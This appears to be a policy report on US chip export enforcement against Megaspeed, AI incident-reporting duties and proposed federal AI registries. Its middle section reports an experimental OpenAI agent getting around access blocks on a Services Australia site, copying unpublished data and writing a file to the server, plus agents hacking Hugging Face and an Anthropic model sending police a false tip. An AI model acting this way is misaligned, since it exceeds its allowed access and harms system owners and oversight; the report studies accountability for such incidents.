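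It isn't publicly known when BIS heard about the boxes. Senator Mike Rounds asked Huang when Nvidia had told Commerce that it had stopped selling, and Huang said he didn't know the details, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. The timing matters because Megaspeed had refused a private inspector. BIS can put a buyer on its Unverified List, a public warning milder than the Entity List, when its own checks cannot confirm the buyer's good faith. Refusing Nvidia had no such consequence, and BIS might never have learned of it.

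### June or October?

Nvidia maintains that it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. But a House committee's summary of Teter's interview on 2 December 2026 refers to a decision in October 2025 to block sales. The Straits Times reports that Teter said he may not have told Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia about that decision, so some of them may have kept selling equipment containing Nvidia chips to Megaspeed.

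The most likely explanation is that Nvidia stopped dealing with Megaspeed itself in June, then decided in October that other companies should not supply Megaspeed with Nvidia chips either. This would explain why Teter's remark was about customers. It also fits Malaysian trade records, which show that in November 2025 Megaspeed brought in roughly $787 million worth of GB300 processors, an Nvidia product, at least 17,544 in all. But those processors could have been ordered before June, and neither Nvidia nor the committee has publicly reconciled the dates. The committee's summary may instead have the month wrong.

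If there were two decisions, resellers had no instruction from Nvidia for the first four months, and some may have had none for the next thirteen. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has also asked whether Nvidia's restrictions covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). If the June list named only Megaspeed, an order from its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, might have gone through.

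### What Singapore asked for

Singapore could see the declarations that companies made when they bought servers and shipped them through its port to Malaysia, but not where the servers went next. In March 2025 its law and home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, publicly asked the US and Malaysia for information, saying, "We have no visibility beyond our borders" (CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*). Commerce already had an open case on Megaspeed, but Singapore's officials say they first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June, when BIS arrived to check it.

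The US joint statement describes that check as a joint effort with Singapore's police. Singapore describes a BIS check and a separate police interview of the chief executive, Alice Huang, on the same day. Both accounts could be true if the police joined a visit that the Americans had arranged, but in that case BIS had told the police little beforehand.

The police impounded Alice Huang's passport and tried to find out whether the purchase declarations were false. They needed records from Supermicro, an American server maker, which gave them limited cooperation. They asked US officials for help on 7 July and repeatedly from September, and say they received little. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over the declarations, and returned her passport. They barred her from returning to Singapore because they judged that she had played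 down her role in Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but Megaspeed has said that Singapore's investigation ended without action against it.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so it could act only on a breach of its own law. US officials may have had good reasons to hold back evidence from a criminal case. But Singapore investigated without American help, so its failure to find enough evidence is a weak argument for Alice Huang's innocence.

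### Inside Commerce

In late summer 2025 Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, to ask whether the bureau had been involved in Alice Huang's detention. Over the next few weeks BIS staff were ordered to clear any request to Nvidia with Kessler and not to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in external communications, according to *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources. Teter also emailed the investigators to request a meeting. They declined, and some feared the contact could compromise the case because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject, IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy* reports. Kessler told the investigators to handle the matter according to the rules.

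Late that year the Justice Department asked BIS to pause. Bloomberg's sources say BIS had enough evidence to go ahead but made no progress afterwards. There is no proof that Nvidia's calls caused the pause, and NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that the sequence of events doesn't establish it. Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and ask for guidance.

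In a letter of 13 October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed (Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that the company belonged on the Entity List, "but Commerce has the pen" (Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026)).

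The procedure makes Bessent's complaint plausible. The committee that runs the list can add a name by majority vote and has 30 days to decide, but the 30 days begin only when the chair, the Commerce Department, circulates the proposal. A department that wants a company listed can therefore be left waiting indefinitely. According to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts' MEGA Act would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days.

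Opinions differ on why Commerce waited. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said in NPR's *Sen. Van Hollen on Nvidia scandal* (2026) that the evidence indicates Lutnick "knew that these troubling things were happening and did nothing about it". Four unnamed people familiar with the department made similar claims to CBS News. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference "completely false". Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

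Another possible explanation is that Commerce had stopped adding companies to the Entity List as a matter of policy. It added none between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, a period that began around the time of a trade truce with China. It also held off on listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). If so, better evidence against Megaspeed would not have changed the outcome.

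News coverage in November 2026 probably prompted the listing. Bessent complained on 13 November, and Commerce listed Megaspeed ten days later.

### How much can BIS check?

BIS is small for the amount of trade it polices. Its 2025 budget was about $191 million, roughly one-seventieth of what Megaspeed alone may have spent on Nvidia servers. Early that year, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

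More staff would not have shortened the last stage of the Megaspeed case, because a listing needs a decision rather than another inspection. More staff may not have helped in other cases either. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes a source who counted 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips that slowed or stopped in 2025. Investigators grew frustrated and began passing cases to the FBI. One case that began at BIS concerned Supermicro. The Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling, which he denies. These accounts come from anonymous sources unhappy with their superiors, but Congress may soon be able to test them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has asked for the results of every check on AI chips in Asia, including any that Commerce cancelled, according to RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is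 Pulling on a Thread* (2026).

End-use checks also have a weakness that more funding won't fix. An inspector compares the machines on site with a record of what the buyer received, so an incomplete record makes the result look better than it is. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records found that Nvidia's count of the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed was about 50,000 too low. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips it found there. Megaspeed argues that inspections by Nvidia, the US and Malaysia all found no violations. This is evidence in its favour, but its strength depends on whether the inspectors had a complete record of what Megaspeed received.

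GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave private inspections to local salespeople, who have an incentive to keep selling.

### The case for waiting

A public listing can spoil an investigation. Suspects who learn from it that the government is watching may destroy records, move goods or leave the country. Prosecutors may also want a company to keep trading for a while so they can find out who else is involved.

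This argument weakened early in Megaspeed's case. Its chief executive spoke to BIS investigators in June 2025, and newspapers reported the investigation that October. After that, Megaspeed could have learned little more about the case from a listing, except that officials were confident enough to act. The notice Commerce eventually published cited only a risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*. The criminal investigation was still open, so by then Commerce evidently thought it could list the company while an investigation continued.

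The argument that officials needed proof is stronger. Huang testified that computers containing Nvidia chips have reached China illegally, but that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed sent them. Much of what worried officials was also legal. A Malaysian data centre could rent computing power to a Chinese company without breaking US law, and a rule requiring licences for exports to many such data centres took effect only in November 2026. A listing can destroy most of a company's business and harm its partners. Commerce also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent money to Speedmatrix. Alibaba calls that listing a mistake and says Apex never diverted restricted chips (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

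Still, the Entity List requires reasonable cause, not proof of a crime, and waiting also carries risks. If a GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, the 17,544 processors that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 could reach 10^26 operations in a little over two months, on the assumptions used earlier. A listing that summer would probably have made the sellers apply for licences that BIS meant to refuse. McGuire doubts this, because Commerce left out a clause that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and most of Nvidia's processors come from Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already brings these chips under US control.

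### What a confidential flag would have required

BIS could warn sellers about a buyer without listing it publicly. Its July 2024 guidance describes "red flag" letters, which it uses to tell a seller that a named customer may be diverting goods. The seller may still make the sale, but must first look more closely at the customer. A stricter "is informed" letter requires the seller to get a licence.

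BIS could not have warned everyone who could supply Megaspeed without a list of the server makers and distributors that handled Nvidia's chips. In May 2025 it had asked Nvidia for records of indirect sales, but if Bloomberg is right, the figures Nvidia gave the government were far too low. Nvidia could have forwarded the warning itself. In November 2026 it told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of servers containing its chips to four Southeast Asian countries, so it had a way to reach those partners.

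Each letter would also have had to name Megaspeed's affiliates, because a seller who knew only the parent's name could have supplied, in good faith, any of the six other companies that Commerce eventually listed with it. BIS staff would have needed permission to write the letters because, according to Bloomberg, orders from late summer 2025 barred them from mentioning Megaspeed or Speedmatrix to outsiders.

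A secret flag is harder to correct than a public one, because a company can't contest a warning it hasn't seen. If the letters had expired after, say, 90 days, BIS would have had to renew them, list Megaspeed publicly or drop the matter. The secrecy might not have lasted that long anyway, because a buyer can guess the reason when all its suppliers stop delivering in the same week.

Some of the sellers were also under suspicion. Investigators had not ruled out Nvidia, and Singapore was looking into Supermicro. A letter that explained the evidence could have warned the people BIS wanted to investigate. An "is informed" letter would have carried less risk, because it doesn't have to tell the seller what investigators know.

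## When must an AI company tell a government what it has found?

When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, no general law required it to tell BIS. AI developers usually have no legal duty to tell a government when they find that one of their models has broken into someone else's computer, or that a user may be planning an attack. California and the EU require reports of the most serious incidents, and New York soon will, but those rules probably would not have covered the two best-known recent cases. In one, OpenAI waited four weeks to tell Australia that its agent had hacked a government website. In the other, OpenAI banned a Canadian user over violent content but did not tell the police, and she killed eight people eight months later.

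### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website where researchers can look up statistics. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent was an experimental model for internal use and did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried to get unpublished data from another health agency and failed. It then got around the blocks on the Medicare site, copied unpublished statistics, read internal files and wrote a test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

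Most of the dates come from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts in order. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States). OpenAI didn't notice for almost eight weeks. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then began searching the records of billions of past test and training runs. By 12 August its security team had written up the Medicare breach.

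Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. About a week before the notice, while the government still did not know, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Either Altman knew and missed an easy chance to tell Marles, or the news had not reached him in about three weeks.

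According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the notice arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September as a five-paragraph email to an address where the public report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and its staff first saw the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday the 11th. On Monday they began testing whether the flaw was real, and on Tuesday they confirmed it. At 5.26 that afternoon they told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency responsible for national cyber defence, and at 6 p.m. they took the site offline.

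News of the incident then spread slowly within the government. Services Australia had rated its impact "low", and a briefing for the agency's minister on 18 September stated that it had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the government's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until the 19th. The agency had not thought to involve the institute until someone in the minister's office suggested it, noting that "we will get asked when they were advised".

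The prime minister's office heard of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for 54 of those days and knew without telling Australia for another 29. The remaining nine passed inside the Australian government. A rule requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would have made OpenAI notify Australia by 15 August. If the government had still taken nine days, the prime minister's office would have heard by 24 August, almost four weeks sooner. The rule would not have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because the 72 hours would have started only at discovery.

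OpenAI and Services Australia both held back to check the facts first. That makes sense before an agency shuts down a public service, but it is a weaker reason not to warn a server's owner. A two-line message in August would have let Services Australia search its own logs. Instead, the site stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the flaw, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too.

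OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded most of this to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his testimony that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The State Department's cables about revoked visas had similarly gone to the wrong office. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own. OpenAI's new policy is to notify at once, even with partial information.

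The company has since reported another breach faster, telling the New South Wales government within 48 hours. It could do this because it now monitors models in real time during training and sets off an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. But this was a single notice, sent during intense national attention, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change.

OpenAI's rivals have also been slow. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July went undetected for 72 days, and Google needed about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. An executive cites both delays in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* His firm sells security services, which gives him a reason to stress the problem, but the companies supplied the dates. OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about an earlier incident in Germany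 while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to Reuters reporting in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

### What Australia plans to require

The government ordered a rapid review in September, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. It has not published the review itself, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested was for reasons of national security. Four of the recommendations concern who must tell whom:

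- The government should consider mandatory reporting, within a set time, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause.
- It should explore ways to encourage prompt reports, including of near misses, such as legal protection for developers that come forward.
- It should make clear when its own agencies must report an incident and to whom.
- It should consider new criminal offences, including one for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

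The published recommendation only asks the Australian government to consider a rule requiring companies to report rogue models, and EconoTimes points out that it sets no start date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* made this sound more definite, reporting that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report such models immediately. Albanese described the recommendation in similar terms. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Until Parliament passes one, a developer whose agent breaks into an Australian server has no specific duty to report it.

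Australian law already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks on their own systems, in some cases within 12 hours. This works when the victim is the first to notice the attack. In the Medicare case, only the company that made the intruding AI knew, so a new rule has to require AI companies to report.

Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government quickly or refuse independent tests of their models. The AI Safety Institute would do the testing, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have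 broken the proposed laws.

Heavier penalties for a breach give developers more reason not to report it. A developer that discovers a breach nobody else has noticed risks punishment if it reports the breach, but if it stays silent, it risks punishment only if someone finds out. To protect developers that report, the review proposes extending Australia's "limited use" rules, which since 2024 have restricted how the government can use what a company tells ASD about a cyber incident. CIRCIA would restrict American regulators in much the same way.

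A parliamentary committee has since recommended in its final report that regulators should not be able to base penalties on information that a company had to give them about possible unauthorised activity, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties on what they found. It will be hard to separate independent findings from those that depend on a company's disclosure. For example, Services Australia might find traces of the agent in its own logs, but only because OpenAI had told it where to look. If Parliament protects such evidence, a company could in effect gain immunity by reporting early, but without that protection the rule would do little for a company whose victim keeps good logs.

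The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants AI company executives to face criminal liability, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. The threat of prosecution would certainly get executives' attention, but it might also lead them to consult lawyers before telling anyone, which would delay the report. Parliament could reduce this problem by punishing late reports far more severely than accidents, since the company controls when it reports.

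The duty on agencies may matter as much as the duty on companies. Services Australia has a poor record with another kind of notice, the reports it owes when it loses control of personal information. An official audit, summarised in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, found that it processed only 27 per cent of confirmed breaches in the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Privacy breaches go through a different process from hacking reports, so the figure doesn't explain the four days in September, but it is a reason to doubt that a faster email from OpenAI would have received an equally fast response.

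Britain is considering similar steps. Its government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British law.

### When a user may be dangerous

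OpenAI can check its own records to see what its agent did, but it is much harder for a company to judge what a user will do.

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities". Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five children at a school, and then herself.

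OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact police only if an account indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". After the shooting, OpenAI confirmed this rule and said it had seen no credible or imminent planning, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*. That judgement may have been correct under the rule, since the attack was still eight months away. But a test of imminence will usually miss someone who is seriously interested in violence but has not yet formed a plan.

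The ban also made OpenAI lose track of her. She opened a second account, which the company did not find until police had released her name (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI updates alarm systems after murder suspect’s ChatGPT use*). Like Nvidia's no-sell list, the ban was a flag that nobody outside the company could see, and in this case it did not work reliably even within OpenAI.

OpenAI changed its policy under pressure from Canadian ministers. It wrote to the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, that it had already changed how it refers violent cases to police over the previous months, and that it would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. Altman apologised to the town in April.

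David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient" and wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that his province sued OpenAI in California in September over its failure to warn. Other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police, which would mean the company put its image ahead of its own reviewers' judgement. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this.

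The law left the decision to OpenAI. Canada's privacy statute for businesses allows a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, but does not require it to. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring a company that hosts users' content to tell the police promptly if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. The Act's drafters had social networks and web hosts in mind, and it is unsettled how far the duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

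OpenAI said it set a high threshold because unannounced police visits to people's homes can cause distress and reports intrude on users' privacy, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Both concerns grow with the number of users, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions. If it had 500 million, and one in 100,000 wrote something each year that looked like planning for violence, reporting them all would send police 5,000 reports a year. Many would concern novelists, teenagers showing off, or people describing thoughts they would never act on. Some people describing such thoughts may be using the chatbot because they are afraid to tell anyone else, and a lower threshold could drive them away from help.

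The concern about police at the door is partly about how police handle reports. Officers could compare a report with what they already know before deciding whether to visit. In this case they knew a good deal, because Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with them. Roblox, the games platform, had banned her over a game that simulated a mass shooting, and she had posted about her psychotic breaks and her interest in mass shooters. Nobody had all of this information, which together might have persuaded someone to act, even though each piece was a weak lead by itself.

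A report from OpenAI might not have prevented the attack. Police had met the attacker several times without foreseeing it, and a report about conversations from June might only have been added to a file that had led nowhere. The stronger argument for reporting is that police can combine a lead with others, which OpenAI cannot do. The privacy objection remains, because a company has to scan everyone's conversations to find such leads. OpenAI was already doing this when it flagged the account, so a duty to report would not have added to the surveillance in this case, but it would have sent more of the results to the state.

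### The duties now in force

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already require developers to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also creates the state's registry, will do so from January.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must the recipient tell anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, police or another suitable authority | No, but it may tell the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies |
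| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, in terms modelled on California's | 72 hours from when the developer knows, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No fixed duty to tell federal agencies |
| EU AI Act, article 55, since August 2025 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models, normally one trained with more than 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No set duty or deadline |
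| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | The same, graded by severity | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The same | The same |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four events:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
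2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by its scale, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

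The Medicare breach does not seem to fit any of the four events, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around the Australian government's controls, not OpenAI's. The Tumbler Ridge case does not fit either, because the definition concerns what happens to a model or what a model does. The 24-hour rule applies only if one of the four events has already occurred, so a user who is about to kill someone does not trigger it alone, even though the rule sounds as if it would cover that case.

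Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights from a Californian laboratory and nobody was injured, SB 53 would not require the laboratory to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The narrow wording spares the state thousands of minor reports, among which a small office might miss an important one. But a report of a theft is most useful before anyone has used the weights to cause harm.

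The EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, covers more incidents. A serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, and the code expressly includes stolen weights, models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems, and cyberattacks. If the code's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, counted from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 17 August. The limit may not have applied, because the AI Act governs models on the European market and this was an unreleased model that hacked a server in Australia.

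The code also deals well with the problem that made OpenAI wait, because a developer can meet a short deadline without having finished its investigation. It sends a first report with what it knows, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and sends a final version within 60 days of the incident's end. Updates would have been useful in Australia. In September, Marles said the agent's contact with three other sites, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's, seemed to have been normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The state's premier later said that an OpenAI agent had got into one of the bureau's research databases, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

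The maximum penalties differ greatly between California and the EU. A large developer that fails to report in California risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

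None of the rules in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model. If the Medicare server had been in Los Angeles and the breach serious enough to fall under SB 53, OpenAI could have met its duty by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, without telling the server's owner. Australia may do better, since Head Topics reports that its time limit is meant to cover notice to affected parties.

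The agency that receives a report also decides whether to pass it on. California's emergency office may send a report to the FBI or to CAISI, but it has no deadline and must first weigh the developer's trade secrets and security. CIRCIA's 24-hour rule is not in force and would bind only federal agencies, and bills in Congress to create a federal reporting system have not passed. The EU has written a stricter rule for a different group, the makers of "high-risk" AI systems such as those that screen job applicants, but the rules for those systems do not yet apply. Once they do, a national authority that receives a report of a serious incident with such a system will have to notify the Commission immediately.

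## What would the proposed registries of developers and models record, and whom would they tell?

Three bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would have the federal government collect the kind of information that California now collects and New York soon will. None of them is law. One would register large AI developers, another would register models, and the third would require incident reports without a registry. Nearly all the information would go to the Commerce Department or to NIST, the standards institute inside it. None of the bills would require Commerce to pass an incident report to the FBI, the NSA or CISA.

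### The reporting rules of 2023 to 2025

The federal government collected some of this information for about a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who owned and held the model weights, explain how they protected them, and share their safety test results. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industry for defence purposes, and began demanding reports in January 2024.

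In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring companies to report every quarter whether they had trained such a model or acquired such a cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent each reporting company questions, which it would have had 30 days to answer. For the next seven quarters, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to cross the thresholds, and estimated that the paperwork would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The proposal set no timetable for BIS to share the answers with other agencies.

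President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule, which it never issued. The vetting of chemical plant workers had ended because Congress let a law expire. The AI reports were even easier to end, because they depended on an order that the next president could revoke on his first day.

### What a developer would put on file

The most detailed plan for a registry is in the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would cover "large" frontier developers, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the states but its own test of size. To count as large, a developer and its affiliates must together have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.

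New York's threshold for registration is $500 million in revenue in one year. A young lab that had spent $2 billion of its investors' money and had $60 million in revenue would have to register with the federal government but not with New York. If it had no revenue, it would not have to register with either.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would keep the registry. Starting a year after the bill became law, large developers would need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would list names, offices, main owners and three contact people, almost the same items as New York's.

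A private developer would have to name as main owners everyone who has owned 5 per cent or more of it at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded developer would name only owners of 50 per cent or more, and most such companies have none. Securities law already makes investors disclose stakes above 5 per cent in publicly traded companies, which is a fair reason to ask for less. But a developer that went public could leave its former owners out of its next statement.

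Under the 5 per cent rule, three allied funds with 4.9 per cent each could together hold nearly 15 per cent of a private developer without appearing in the registry, unless the Under Secretary's rules treated them as one owner. No clause requires anyone to compare the owners with the Entity List, the Treasury's lists or any other watch-list. The Under Secretary would design the form, however, and could ask for the birth dates or company numbers needed for such a comparison.

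A developer would have to renew its statement every year, and also by the day it transferred ownership of a frontier model or the information on file materially changed. The transfer rule would not be enough to track models from owner to owner. The statement doesn't have to list the developer's models, so the renewed version need not identify the model transferred or its buyer. Licensing a copy of the weights to a partner, without selling the model, would not trigger a renewal.

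The Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers that had filed, without their contact details. It is unclear whether the list would include the owners.

A developer that failed to file, gave false information or didn't pay its fee would owe $10,000 a day, ten times New York's daily penalty. Over a year that comes to $3.65 million, about 1 per cent of what the smallest covered developer spends on AI.

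The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for registration but not lower them. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could require that company to register.

### Incidents, police and auditors

Any frontier developer, large or not, would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one has occurred. The definition is wider than California's because theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count even if nobody is hurt.

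The Medicare breach might therefore have counted, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. If it had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it to Washington within 72 hours, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to tell the server's owner.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours. The 72-hour rule for reporting to Commerce applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that a report to the police replaces the report to Commerce. On that reading, the local police might hear about the most urgent incidents while the federal AI office did not. The sponsors probably meant to require both reports, and adding a few words would make that clear.

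State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports, and those who did could also sue developers that broke the reporting rules. However, they would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline, so an Under Secretary who opposed the idea could delay it by not writing them.

The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time so the developer couldn't withhold a bad one. An auditor that found a violation could refer it to the US Attorney General and to the state attorneys general who had opted in. If the auditor determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter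 to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, and would have to send a copy to four congressional committees within three days. If he decided against an order, he would not have to tell Congress about the auditor's warning.

### A registry of models at NIST

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposes to register models instead of companies. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), NIST would set up a registry within 90 days, and every provider would have to register a frontier model before releasing it. The bill leaves most of the registry's contents to NIST. It mentions only one item, the provider's statement that it has submitted the model to a test facility at the NSA. NIST would also write rules for contesting the need to register and for removing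 a model.

Warner defines a frontier model by its abilities rather than the computing power used to train it. A model counts if it performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. This would catch a small but dangerous model that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss. The definition is harder to apply than a threshold, though, because a developer can count operations but can't easily tell what someone else might modify its model to do.

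A new board at NIST would develop tests to determine which abilities qualify. The registry would be due in 90 days, but the board would have 120 days to hold its first meeting, so NIST might have to open the registry before anyone had agreed which models belonged in it.

The provider would have to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The executive order of June 2026 allows similar access only if the developer agrees. If NIST determined that a provider had released a model without giving the NSA this access, NIST would have to notify the Attorney General. The Attorney General would then give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and provide the access. A provider that did not comply would owe at least $100,000 a day after that.

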